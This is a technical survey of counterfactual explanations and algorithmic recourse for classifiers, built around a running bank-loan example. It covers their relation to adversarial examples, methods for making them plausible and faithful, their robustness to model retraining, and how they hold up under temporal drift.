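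They also prove upper bounds on the distance between the solutions when the settings don't match. The bounds are smaller for inputs whose score is already close to the target, which suggests that borderline applicants get explanations nearly identical to attacks. No case in their experiments exceeded the bounds, but they can be very loose. With λ = 1 and c = 2.4, the two solutions for the refused applicant are about £900 apart, while the bound is about £21,500.

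A similar result holds for methods that search with a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers into a realistic input. C-CHVAE searches this way for counterfactuals, and an attack called NAE does so for adversarial examples. The two methods solve the same problem if they use the same generative model and neither has to keep any features fixed.

Pawelczyk and colleagues then used real data to check how closely the methods agree on which features to change most. On the Adult Income and COMPAS datasets, the average rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.97 between Wachter's method and the two attacks it resembles, and 0.90 to 1.00 between C-CHVAE and NAE. It was 0.57 to 0.86 when only one of the two methods used a generative model. Agreement therefore depended more on whether the methods used a generative model than on whether they were designed to explain or to deceive. The experiments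 allowed every feature to change, but a recourse tool would normally keep some fixed, which would make it less like an attack.

### What makes an attack an attack

Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether organisations that issue counterfactuals are tricking their own models. Freiesleben argues that this depends on the true label. Suppose a perfect classifier labels every picture of a digit correctly. The smallest change that makes it label a particular three as a nine will produce a picture that resembles the three but really is a nine. This picture is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier has labelled it correctly. The same search can produce both, but the concepts differ because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be.

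Freiesleben adds a less important difference, which is how much extra distance is acceptable in attacks and in counterfactuals. An attack that changes the input a little more than necessary still works, and may even fool other models more reliably, but a counterfactual with an unnecessary change can mislead. Suppose a bank would approve an applicant if she had more savings, and her explanation changes both her savings and her gender. The statement is true, but she will think her gender counted against her when it made no difference. By this standard, weak counterfactuals are not strictly counterfactuals, though Freiesleben accepts that they may still be useful explanations.

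The true label is much harder to establish for a loan than for a digit, where it is easy to see. In one of Freiesleben's examples, a bank's model has learned that people with more pets are more likely to repay. An applicant who would have got the loan with two more pets can add two goldfish to the form, since no one keeps official records of them. Her false entry is an attack, but the bank could give her the same change as an explanation. To find out whether the model misclassifies people with two more pets, the bank would have to lend to them and wait to see whether they repay. Some altered inputs have no true label. There is no fact about how a student with a grade average of −1.6 would perform in law school, so a counterfactual with that average is neither right nor wrong about the world.

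### Pockets without a real example

Before new outcomes are known, one can at least check whether a counterfactual is connected to cases that the model got right. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) defines a counterfactual as justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example with the same outcome without crossing the decision boundary. Suppose no one in the band model's training data with savings between £10,000 and £12,000 repaid a loan. The band is then an isolated region of approvals that contains no correctly approved training example, so every counterfactual in it is unjustified.

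The researchers look for such pockets by drawing a ball around the input that just reaches the nearest correctly classified example of the other class. They fill it with random points, run each point through the model, and link points that have the new outcome and lie close together. If any group of linked points contains no real example, they search further out, one layer at a time, until each group either connects to a real example or stops growing.

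They applied this test to random forests with 200 trees and, on one dataset, to a support vector machine, another common type of classifier.

| Dataset and model | Cases with a pocket nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals in pockets |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Artificial half-moons, forest | 37% | 7% |
| Boston house prices, forest | 63% | 16% |
| Boston house prices, support vector machine | 29% | 6% |
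| Reoffending, forest | 81% | 27% |

A nearby pocket does harm only if the search ends in it. Laugel and colleagues ran three counterfactual methods on the cases with the highest risk, where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were in pockets. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the results were justified. On the Iris data, the share fell to 63% for two of the methods, but so few points there were in pockets that this figure is unlikely to rest on more than a handful of flowers. The methods that did best put less emphasis on distance and more on the model's confidence or on changing few features. They probably avoided the pockets by moving further into the other class.

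Being justified is a weak requirement. The additive model approves everyone on one side of a straight line, so any two approved points can be connected by a path that stays on that side. An income of −£10,000 with savings of £30,000 scores 50, which is enough for approval, so it counts as justified if the model has correctly approved at least one real person. A counterfactual can also be unjustified and still be true of the model.

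### Realistic counterfactuals that describe the generator

A popular way to keep counterfactuals plausible is to search only among inputs that a generative model can produce. REVISE, for example, uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress inputs into a short code and rebuild them. It searches by changing this code, so every candidate resembles the data the autoencoder learned from.

The drawback is that the explanation then depends on two models. Suppose a bank trains a generative model on its past customers, and all those with savings of £10,000 or more earned at least £35,000. To explain the band model's refusal, the method returns an income of £35,000 and savings of £10,000. This is valid and plausible, but the refused applicant will conclude that she has to earn another £5,000. The band model ignores income, so the change in income comes entirely from the generative model.

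*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) shows the results of using three methods to turn a nine into a seven for a simple digit classifier. Wachter's method produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original nine, a second method produced something like an adversarial example, and REVISE produced a much more convincing seven. The classifier labeled all three as sevens with high confidence. Someone who saw only the REVISE image might conclude that the classifier had learned what a seven looks like, without knowing that it also labels a barely altered nine as a seven.

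### Asking the classifier what a seven looks like

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the real distribution of the target class, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution the model has learned for that class. This is narrower than the usual meaning of faithfulness. The classifier does label the barely altered nine a seven, so the example accurately reflects its decision, but the image may still be unlike a typical seven in the distribution the classifier has learned.

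To find out what the classifier has learned, they treat its raw score for a class as a measure of how typical an input is. The energy E of an input is minus this score, so inputs that the model strongly associates with the class have low energy. They start from a random input and repeatedly apply the step

new x = x − (step size) × ∇E(x) + a little random noise,

where ∇E(x) is the direction in which energy rises fastest. After 500 steps, they have one sample of what the model associates with the class. They generate several and calculate two averages for a counterfactual x′:

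unfaithfulness = average distance from x′ to the generated samples

implausibility = average distance from x′ to real training examples of the target class.

Their search method, ECCCo, starts at the original input and changes it step by step to reduce

classification loss + λ₁ × distance from the original + λ₂ × energy + λ₃ × set-size penalty.

The first two terms serve the same purpose as in Wachter's method, and the energy term pulls the counterfactual towards inputs that are typical of the new class under the model.

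The set-size penalty comes from conformal prediction, which replaces a single predicted label with a set of possible ones. The method uses held-out labelled cases, each scored as one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. The threshold is a value that most of these scores, say 90%, don't exceed. If it is 0.7, the set for a new input contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. A picture to which the model gives a 55% probability of being a seven and a 40% probability of being a nine gets both labels. A smoothed form of the penalty steers the search towards inputs whose set contains only one label.

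### How faithful, and to what

Altmeyer and colleagues tested ECCCo on three artificial datasets, three tables of financial and housing data, and two sets of images. They also tried a variant, ECCCo+, that changes the input only along the main directions in which the data vary. The table shows the results for California Housing, where the task is to predict whether house prices in a district are above the median. Lower numbers are better.

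| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| | ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 |
| Networks trained to generate data too | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| | ECCCo+ | 1.28 | 0.60 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were 9% closer to the model's own samples than Wachter's were, but 72% further from real districts. The researchers regard this as a success, because explanations of a model that hasn't learned what real districts look like should not look realistic. For networks trained to generate data as well as classify it, ECCCo did better than Wachter's method on both measures. The researchers conclude that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned plausible explanations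 for the data.

REVISE was as faithful as ECCCo for the networks that also generate data, so a separate generative model seems to do little harm when the classifier has itself learned the data well. The risk is greatest with ordinary classifiers, which most organisations use.

The comparison somewhat favours ECCCo, which minimises energy, because the unfaithfulness score measures distance to low-energy samples. ECCCo's gains were also tiny on handwritten digits, where the scores for a simple network ranged from 0.243 to 0.248.

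An ordinary classifier may not have learned a distribution at all. Its training rewards it for scoring the right class above the others on real inputs, and doesn't penalise it for giving high scores to nonsense. Under the additive model, energy keeps falling as income and savings rise, so the most "typical" approved applicant would have infinite income and savings. Only the distance term would stop ECCCo from recommending this, and Altmeyer and colleagues report that the method does sometimes overshoot. Its samples do show where the model's score for a class is high, but this describes the interior of the class, not the boundary. ECCCo's counterfactuals are also generally further from the original input than those of Wachter's method, so they are less useful for locating the boundary.

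### Training the model to have plausible counterfactuals

In his doctoral dissertation, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) simplifies ECCCo and then uses it for a different purpose. He drops the set-size penalty because faithfulness depended mainly on energy. On California Housing, removing the penalty had changed the unfaithfulness score by only 0.01.

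He then uses counterfactuals to train the classifier itself. In each round of training, a search generates counterfactuals for some of the training cases. Training lowers the energy of real examples of the target class and raises the energy of the counterfactuals, until the model no longer finds unrealistic inputs more typical than real ones. The search also passes through slightly altered inputs on its way to each counterfactual, and the method reuses these as adversarial examples that the model must learn to resist. (Altmeyer defines adversarial examples by the small size of the change, and so departs from Freiesleben's criterion of misclassification.)

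Across nine datasets, this training reduced implausibility by 16% on average compared with ordinary training. The reduction was 59% on one artificial dataset, but implausibility did not change significantly on Adult. The models also became much more resistant to attacks. However, the same search found valid counterfactuals less often, in 68% of cases instead of 99% on Adult and in 72% instead of 100% on credit-card default data. Altmeyer expected this, since the training is meant to remove small, unrealistic changes that flip a decision.

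The method makes explanations more realistic by moving the model's decision boundary. This is useful to a bank that is still building its model or willing to train it further. It doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why last year's model rejected her application, because the counterfactuals describe a different model.

### Which boundary is the true one?

The true boundary could mean the whole mathematical surface where the decision switches, or only the part that real cases reach.

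The argument for examining the whole decision boundary is that the model will classify any input it receives, including inputs with typing errors, faulty sensor readings or false information from applicants. An auditor who checked only inputs similar to those of past customers would miss the regions where the model behaves most strangely.

The argument for focusing on the part of the boundary that data reach is that most people want an explanation to predict decisions about real cases, which the rest of the boundary may not affect. Laugel and colleagues show two classifiers trained on the same flower data, both with a test accuracy of 78%. One has a small pocket of one class deep inside another class's region, and the other assigns a class to a distant corner that contains no flowers. Counterfactuals from these places would suggest that the models classify real flowers differently, although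 their predictions differ only where there are no flowers.

It is hard to say exactly which part of the boundary the data reach, though, because any definition needs a cut-off for how many cases must be nearby, and a strict cut-off may leave nothing. Real threes and fives are so different that the boundary between them runs through a gap with almost no data. A plausible counterfactual must then lie well beyond the boundary, among the real fives, and the better it represents them, the less precisely it locates the crossing. The opposite happened in the experiments of Gemou and colleagues, where the unsupported flips ended far from real examples. Loan applicants who repay and those who default are much more alike than threes and fives, so the boundary between them is more likely to pass through an area with many real cases.

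The boundary seems better defined as the whole surface, because that depends only on the model. The populated part also depends on which population is chosen, but it is what an applicant or a loan officer usually needs. An explanation can cover both by giving two counterfactuals: the smallest change that flips the decision, and the smallest that also makes the applicant similar to real people with the new outcome. If the first change is much smaller than the second, the applicant is close to a stretch of boundary that the data did little to determine.

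### The populated part moves

The part of a model's boundary that real cases reach can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose all of this year's applicants have incomes between £15,000 and £45,000 and savings of at most £8,000. Under the additive model, the part of the boundary they can reach runs from an income of £45,000 with savings of £2,500 to an income of £34,000 with savings of £8,000. The refused applicant's counterfactual, with an income of £30,000 and savings of £10,000, is outside this part and resembles nobody in the records.

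The next year, the bank starts to lend to retired people, with incomes between £10,000 and £32,000 and savings of up to £20,000. Their applications can fall on the part of the decision boundary that runs from an income of £32,000 with savings of £9,000 to an income of £10,000 with savings of £20,000. This doesn't overlap with the part that the first year's applicants could reach. The counterfactual is just as true of the model as before, but it now describes an ordinary customer. Any plausibility check that relied on the first year's records, such as a generative model trained on those applicants, would still rule it out.

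Explanations can also cause such a shift. In another part of the dissertation, Altmeyer simulates what happens when people act on explanations. In each of 50 rounds, 5% of the people with the unfavourable outcome receive a counterfactual and make exactly the changes it recommends, and the model then trains on the updated data. The simulations covered four artificial and three real datasets, several types of classifier and five existing counterfactual methods. In most simulations, the population with the favourable outcome changed significantly. Wachter's method places people just past the original boundary, where they form a new cluster.

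The simulation probably exaggerates the effect, since no new people arrive and everyone follows the advice exactly. But it shows how a bank's recommendation can make a crossing common when no real case had reached it before.

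## Explanations after the model is retrained

Banks retrain their models when new loans mature, staff correct old records or engineers try other kinds of network. Each retraining moves the decision boundary, so a counterfactual that was valid for the old model may be invalid for the new one.

A counterfactual's robustness to model change is the probability that it stays valid over a stated set of future models. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, write it as

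R(x′) = P(f gives x′ the desired outcome), for a random model f from Q,

where Q is a distribution over the models that might replace the present one. The same counterfactual can have a robustness of 99% under one Q and 50% under another, so the figure means little without a description of Q.

Suppose retraining keeps the additive model's weights but shifts its threshold of 50 by a random amount, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. The refused applicant's income stays at £30,000.

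| Savings in the counterfactual | Score | Chance of approval after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 50 | 50% |
| £11,000 | 52 | 84% |
| £12,000 | 54 | 98% |
| £13,000 | 56 | 99.9% |

The calculation is the same as for errors in the records, except that the boundary moves instead of the applicant. A counterfactual exactly on the boundary remains valid after retraining half the time, because the boundary is equally likely to move either way.

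### Why cheap advice fails first

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, proved a general version of this pattern. If an applicant has two counterfactuals, the one closer to her is on average more likely to become invalid. Search methods that minimise distance therefore tend to choose the advice that is least likely to last. The proof assumes that the boundary is as likely to move one way as the other, and that it is on average equally far from her in the direction of each counterfactual. A longer change then takes her further past the boundary. Without the second assumption, a counterfactual may be further away only because the boundary is, and then the extra distance gives no protection.

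They also calculated how many counterfactuals fail when a flat boundary moves a distance D into the approved region. If the counterfactuals lie an average distance of a past the old boundary, and these distances follow an exponential distribution, the share that fails is

1 − e^(−D/a).

If the counterfactuals lie an average of £1,000 past the boundary, a shift of £500 invalidates 39% of them and a shift of £2,000 invalidates 86%. These figures use an exponential distribution, which comes from assuming that the search is equally likely to stop at every step. That assumption is at best a rough description of real software.

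Rawal and colleagues trained one model on bail decisions from 1978 and another of the same type on decisions from 1980. They did the same with the German Credit dataset and a later version that corrected coding errors. The table shows what share of the counterfactuals generated with Wachter and colleagues' method the second model rejected.

| Type of model | Bail, 1978 to 1980 | German Credit, corrected |
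|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 1% | 37% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.5% | 24% |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 0% |

Accuracy gave no warning. The logistic regression on the bail data was 94% accurate before the update and 95% after it, yet almost none of its advice survived. The larger neural network looks safe in both columns, but it lost 30% of its counterfactuals when the researchers replaced data from schools in Jordan with data from schools in Kuwait. (Those datasets had fewer than 130 pupils each.)

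### Preparing for the worst shift

A search can allow for retraining by requiring that the counterfactual survive a range of changes. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced the first such method, ROAR (Robust Algorithmic Recourse). It minimises

(largest loss at x′ over all permitted shifts of the model's weights) + λ × d(x, x′),

where the loss is high if the shifted model would refuse x′. The search alternates between two steps. It finds the permitted shift that does most damage to the current candidate, and then moves the candidate to reduce that damage.

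For example, suppose each weight of the additive model may change by up to 0.1 while the threshold stays at 50. In the worst case for the applicant, both weights fall, to 0.9 and 1.9. With an income of £30,000, she then needs savings of about £12,100 instead of £10,000. If the weights could change by up to 0.2, she would need about £14,400.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on three data shifts: corrected credit records, later small-business loans, and pupils from a different school. With neural networks, about half of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method survived each shift. ROAR raised the survival rate to 72%, 97% and 97%, but the average total change to the inputs rose from 0.55 to 1.83, from 3.78 to 4.90, and from 10.1 to 21.1. But with logistic regression on the business loans, ROAR's counterfactuals were slightly closer to the original inputs than Wachter's and survived 98%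 of the time instead of 31%, so Wachter's search had evidently stopped well short of the best answer.

For neural networks, ROAR applies its worst-case calculation to a linear surrogate built with LIME, so errors in the surrogate carry over to the counterfactuals. On the credit data, only 78% of these counterfactuals were valid even for the original network.

### Eight kinds of model change

Most researchers who propose a robust method test it on the kind of model change they designed it for. Kostrzewa and Zięba instead test the same counterfactuals against eight kinds of change. Their benchmark uses four datasets covering breast tumours, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity credit (HELOC). For each dataset, they trained five small neural networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each network, they sampled up to 250 unfavourable decisions and used every method to generate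 one counterfactual per decision. They then changed each network in 200 ways, 25 of each kind, and checked which counterfactuals were still valid.

| Kind of change | How the new models differ | Test predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Training data redrawn at random, with repeats | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Different number or width of layers | 4.69% |
| New initialisation | Different random starting weights | 4.57% |
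| Label update | 1% to 10% of training labels flipped | 3.69% |
| Training configuration | Different optimiser or settings | 3.10% |
| Data addition | Extra cases from a reserved pool | 2.18% |
| Data deletion | 1% to 10% of cases removed | 1.87% |
| Bounded parameter perturbation | Small random shifts of the existing weights | 0.95% |

Retraining a network from a new random start changes nearly five times as many predictions as slightly shifting its weights, even though the data and training procedure stay the same. The resulting networks can be almost equally accurate and still have different boundaries, like the classifier heads that Gemou and colleagues compared. Vidal and Ferry (2026) call this the Rashomon effect in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, following the statistician Leo Breiman.

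Two of the eight methods make no allowance for model change. They are Wachter's method and a search for the nearest training case with the favourable outcome. The other six are ROAR, RBR, RobX, BetaRCE, RNCE and APΔS. RBR looks for a point that stays on the favourable side under the worst of a range of data distributions near the boundary. RobX generates random points around a candidate, runs them through the current model, and calculates

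stability = average probability of the desired outcome − standard deviation of that probability.

If a candidate's stability is below a threshold, RobX moves the candidate towards a nearby training case that meets the threshold. Kostrzewa and Zięba ran RobX with a moderate and a strict threshold. BetaRCE, RNCE and APΔS each check candidates against a set of altered models.

The table shows the share of initially valid counterfactuals that stayed valid, averaged over all eight kinds of change. The figure in brackets is the average change per feature, in median absolute deviations.

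| Method | Breast Cancer | Diabetes | Wine Quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 67.8% (1.16) | 58.6% (0.45) | 60.2% (0.31) | 52.1% (0.44) |
| Nearest training case | 94.8% (1.55) | 85.9% (1.20) | 82.0% (0.72) | 83.1% (0.86) |
| ROAR | 94.9% (1.23) | 93.2% (1.31) | 93.1% (0.41) | 92.7% (0.48) |
| RBR | 77.1% (1.10) | 81.7% (0.54) | 76.5% (0.33) | 66.8% (0.49) |
| APΔS | 58.5% (0.69) | 83.5% (0.28) | 95.7% (0.24) | 94.7% (0.36) |
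| BetaRCE | 97.0% (1.86) | 99.3% (1.13) | 97.1% (0.53) | 97.8% (0.92) |
| RNCE | 98.5% (1.57) | 97.9% (1.34) | 98.9% (0.86) | 99.2% (0.95) |
| RobX, moderate | 99.9% (1.92) | 100.0% (1.36) | 99.9% (0.80) | 100.0% (0.96) |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% (2.62) | 100.0% (2.32) | 100.0% (1.30) | 100.0% (1.37) |

The averages don't show how much survival depended on the kind of change. On Breast Cancer, 96% of Wachter's counterfactuals survived small shifts in the weights, but only 50% survived a new initialisation. For APΔS, the figures were 94% and 11%. Across all datasets and kinds of change, the survival rate was at least 99.4% for RobX, at least 95% for RNCE and above 91% for BetaRCE.

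A change that affects fewer than 5% of a model's predictions can invalidate half or more of the counterfactuals. Most test cases are far from the decision boundary, so a modest shift in the boundary doesn't affect them. But a search for the smallest change produces counterfactuals close to the boundary, in the region where the old and new models give different predictions.

But a survival rate of 11% is far below the 50% one would expect for a point on the boundary. The search for the closest counterfactual probably explains the difference. Among all the directions in a space of 30 features, it finds one where this network's boundary is unusually close to the input. Another network trained on the same data will have a boundary that comes closest in other directions, and it will usually be further away in this one. If so, the closest counterfactual reflects a peculiarity of one training run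 more than anything the model learned from the data.

APΔS did much better on Wine Quality and HELOC, although its counterfactuals were still the closest of all. The method requires a limit on how far each weight may shift. Kostrzewa and Zięba set this limit by updating each network on a reserved pool of data and recording the largest shift. The pool had 57 cases for Breast Cancer and 649 for Wine Quality. The limit was about 0.0075 for Breast Cancer and between 0.034 and 0.050 for Wine Quality, so the Wine Quality counterfactuals had to withstand larger changes.

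Being far from the input does little by itself to protect a counterfactual when the model is retrained. The nearest training case was about as far from the input as the counterfactuals from the more robust methods, but on three of the datasets it was 12 to 18 points less robust. A training case can be far from the input and still be close to the decision boundary.

Robustness scores can also omit failures that occur before retraining. On Wine Quality, only 72.8% of ROAR's counterfactuals were valid initially, and 93.1% of those remained valid after retraining. Overall, 67.8% were valid before and after, worse than the 82.0% for the nearest training case. On Breast Cancer, APΔS ran out of time in 9.6% of cases and returned nothing.

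In this benchmark, unlike in the bail and school experiments, all the new models were trained on data from the same population as the old ones. RobX's near-perfect scores are therefore evidence about routine retraining, not about retraining after a recession. The networks were also small and used only numerical features, all of which the methods could change.

### What the guarantees cover

Some of these methods come with a formal guarantee, and each guarantee covers its own set of future models. Kostrzewa and Zięba used the settings below.

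| Method | What it guarantees | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|
| RNCE | The counterfactual stays valid | Every shift of up to 0.005 in each weight, same architecture |
| APΔS | With 99.9% confidence, it stays valid for at least 99.5% of new models | Random weight shifts within a chosen limit, same architecture |
| BetaRCE | With 95% confidence, it stays valid for at least 90% of new models | Models produced in the same way as a sample chosen by the user, here 32 bootstrap models |

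To guarantee robustness, APΔS draws 1,378 random shifts of the model and requires the counterfactual to stay valid under all of them. A counterfactual valid for only 99.5% of shifted models would pass with probability 0.995^1378, or about 0.1%. The guarantee doesn't extend to independent retraining, and widening the limit on weight shifts to include it doesn't work. When Kostrzewa and Zięba estimated the limit from independently trained networks, it was more than 80 times as large on Breast Cancer, and APΔS found no counterfactuals in a small trial. Two networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights, so a limit on the weights is a poor measure of how far the boundary has moved.

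RNCE's counterfactuals remained valid after most retraining in the benchmark, even though its guarantee covers only tiny shifts. That result depends on how the models were retrained, and another way of retraining could invalidate many of the counterfactuals without contradicting the guarantee.

Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, derive a guarantee for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Such a network's prediction is an average over many networks drawn from these distributions. Their method, PSCE (Probabilistically Safe Counterfactual Explanations), looks for a counterfactual to which the average gives a probability of at least 1 − δ, with little variation between the networks. After an update with new data,

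new probability ≥ (1 − δ) − 2√(K/2).

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new distribution of the weights differs from the old one. The proof first shows that the average prediction can change by at most twice the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most √(K/2).

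With δ = 0.05, the probability starts at 95% or more and is certain to stay at 50% or above if K is at most 0.10125. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, since the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 can't change by more than the total variation distance. Without that factor, K could be as large as 0.405.

Even the looser limit allows only small updates, because K adds up over all the weights. Duell and Fan tested the bound on a breast-cancer network with about 4,100 weights. If every weight's mean moved by 1% of its standard deviation, K would already be about 0.21. In their test, they added 1% of the data at a time and updated only the last layer, at a very low learning rate. K stayed below 0.0005, and the guaranteed probability never fell below 96.8%.

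The guarantee therefore covers a Bayesian network that keeps its architecture and learns from additional data, as long as the total change in its weights is small. It doesn't cover a new architecture, and a network retrained from scratch would probably exceed the limit. The bank can't calculate K until it has updated the model, and by then it could run the old counterfactual through the new model. The bound would be more useful if the bank promised applicants to keep K below the limit until a certain date.

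Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, give up the formal guarantee in exchange for a method that works with any type of classifier. They train 40 models on random resamples of the data. For each training case, they calculate the consensus s, which is the average probability that the 40 models give to the favourable outcome. A generative model called a normalizing flow then learns which inputs are typical at each level of consensus. To explain a decision, the method, CROCE, minimises

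total change + α × (shortfall in how typical x′ is at consensus s),

and may choose any s from γ up to 1. The user sets the agreement level γ, and a higher γ moves the counterfactual towards inputs on which more of the models agree.

The threshold γ is a minimum for the models' average probability, although the researchers describe it as the minimum share of models that should agree. If five of ten models give an applicant a 100% chance of approval and the other five give her 40%, the average is 70%, but only half of the models would approve her. The method also doesn't check the 40 models' predictions for the counterfactual itself. It relies on the flow having correctly learned how inputs relate to consensus. Kostrzewa and colleagues therefore say that validity has no formal guarantee, and that robustness may fail if the real change is unlike the variation among the 40 models.

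In tests, the method was highly robust to retraining with extra data and to retraining on a different sample from the same population. With a neural network on HELOC, raising γ from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the share of explanations that survived retraining on different samples from 92.9% to 97.7%, but it also increased the total change from 2.2 to 3.2.

RobX did much worse here than in the benchmark. With logistic regression on HELOC, at the lowest threshold that made all its counterfactuals valid on the original model, only 43% survived retraining with extra data. At the highest such threshold, all survived, but the total change rose from 1.3 to 4.7. The threshold therefore mattered at least as much as the method. Kostrzewa and colleagues attribute RobX's poor result to badly calibrated probabilities, on which its stability score depends.

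### Durable advice locates the boundary less precisely

Moving a counterfactual away from the boundary makes it more robust but less informative about where the boundary is. Under the additive model, a closest counterfactual with savings of £10,000 gives the refused applicant a point on the boundary. A counterfactual with savings of £13,000 would remain valid after almost any retraining in the earlier example, but it shows only that the boundary lies between £4,000 and £13,000.

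In the extreme case, every model that the bank might plausibly use approves the counterfactual. The applicant then cannot tell from its validity which of those models the bank is using now. The strict version of RobX comes close to this because it guides counterfactuals towards training cases deep inside the favourable region, where two networks with quite different boundaries may well give the same advice.

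RobX tests random points around its answer, so a high stability score suggests that small departures from the advice will not change the decision, whereas a closest counterfactual guarantees nothing about the far side of the boundary. The highest robustness a search can reach may also indicate how wide the approved region is. Under the band model, no approved applicant has savings more than £1,000 from an edge. If retraining shifts the whole band up or down with a standard deviation of £1,000, even the best counterfactual, £11,000, stays approved only 68% of the time. Moving further from the lower edge would bring it closer to the upper one. An applicant who learned that no advice could do better than 68% would have reason to suspect that the approved region was narrow.

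An auditor checking how the current model behaves needs the closest counterfactual, while an applicant who plans to save for two years needs a robust one. A bank could give the applicant both by telling her that £10,000 would have been enough this year and that £13,000 is likely to be enough after the next update. She could then see that £3,000 of the higher amount is a safety margin.

### Explaining the change itself

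A bank can explain what an update changed instead of looking for advice that survives it. Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021) do this in *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* by calculating a counterfactual for the same input under the old and new models and comparing the two. The comparison can reveal that the model's reasons changed even where its decision is the same.

Suppose the bank replaces the additive model with one that scores 2 × income + savings and has a threshold of 76. The applicant is refused under both models and is £5,400 from the boundary in each. But her closest counterfactual has changed from £2,400 more income and £4,800 more savings to £4,800 more income and £2,400 more savings. Income was half as important as savings under the old model and is twice as important under the new one.

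Artelt and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the angle between the two recommended changes equals the angle between the two sets of weights, because the shortest change meets the boundary at a right angle. In the example, this angle is about 37 degrees (cosine 0.8). The linear models in their proof have no separate threshold, so their boundaries can rotate but not shift. If the bank kept the original weights and raised the threshold from 50 to 56, the angle would be zero, although the applicant would now need £13,000 in savings instead of £10,000. Comparing the lengths of the two changes as well as their directions would reveal this shift.

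Nobody can inspect such comparisons for every customer, so the researchers rank inputs by how much the counterfactual's direction has changed. They approximate each direction with the gradient of the model's score to save time. On smartphone data from people walking and climbing stairs, the top-ranked third of inputs showed the same changes as the full set, with much less noise.

In an experiment with credit data, researchers trained a decision tree on applicants aged 35 or under and then retrained it on applicants of all ages. Comparing the counterfactuals showed that the new tree would approve some refused applicants if they asked for a larger loan. A bank would presumably want to know that before using the tree, and an accuracy score would not have shown it.

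*ReasonX* makes such comparisons more flexible by translating decision trees into linear constraints, so a single query can cover several models. It is the only one of the 17 tools in the paper's own comparison that can explain changes over time and across models.

A bank that dislikes what it finds can retrain the model with extra conditions. Artelt and colleagues do this by adding chosen inputs to the training data, labeled with the outcomes the new model should give. In the credit experiment, this removed nearly all the cases in which asking for more money led to approval. A bank can also use this technique to preserve old advice by adding each counterfactual it has issued to the training data as an approved applicant. The new model may still get some of these cases wrong, because the extra examples penalize mistakes but don't rule them out. Even if an old counterfactual stays valid, it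 may no longer be the closest one.

This approach keeps the counterfactual fixed and fits the new boundary to it, so the explanation can be both precise and durable. However, the added examples record what the bank promised, not whether anyone repaid a loan. If the old model was wrong to approve people with savings of £10,000, the new one will learn to repeat the mistake. Kostrzewa and colleagues also object to a similar method because it alters how the model learns and is useless when another organisation manages the model. The bank could keep its promise more simply by judging the applicant's second application with the old model, at least for a fixed period. It would bear the cost of any outdated approvals, but its new model could learn from the repayment records alone.

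## Explanations when the environment drifts or inputs are noisy

Even if the bank judges the second application with the old model, it may refuse the applicant again, because her own circumstances can change while she follows the advice.

Suppose a bank approves a loan only if debt payments take up at most 35% of the applicant's income. An applicant with a ratio of 41% is told to cut it by 6 points. She can manage 0.75 points per quarter, so the cut takes eight quarters. Over that time, rising living costs add 0.5 points per quarter, or 4 points in total. She makes the full cut but ends up at 39%, and the bank refuses her.

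The explanation is still true of the model, which approves people at 35% and would have approved her two years ago with a ratio 6 points lower. The advice failed because it assumed that nothing else would affect her ratio in the meantime, and after eight quarters she needed to cut 10 points to be approved. "Get your ratio down to 35%" would have been better advice than "cut it by 6 points" because the target stayed correct. But a target for one feature is enough only if the model's other features don't drift too.

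### Advice that takes effect later

In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) describe a person's features as a stochastic process, meaning that they change over time and partly at random:

feature at time t = f(its causes, now and in the recent past) + noise.

The function f can change with time, which allows for trends. The classifier and the relation between people's features and their outcomes stay fixed. The bank advises a change θ that takes effect τ steps later, just as enrolling on a degree course affects someone's salary only after she graduates. The aim is to find the least demanding θ that brings the model's expected score at time t + τ to at least one half.

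For a past decision, one can work out an individual's noise from her record. If her debt ratio is 3 points higher than her income and age would predict, those 3 points are her noise, and a counterfactual holds them fixed while changing another variable. This doesn't work for a future decision, because the shocks of the next two years haven't happened yet. De Toni and colleagues prove that nobody can recover an individual's exact future counterfactuals unless the noise has zero variance. Whenever there is noise, individual advice therefore can't be optimal.

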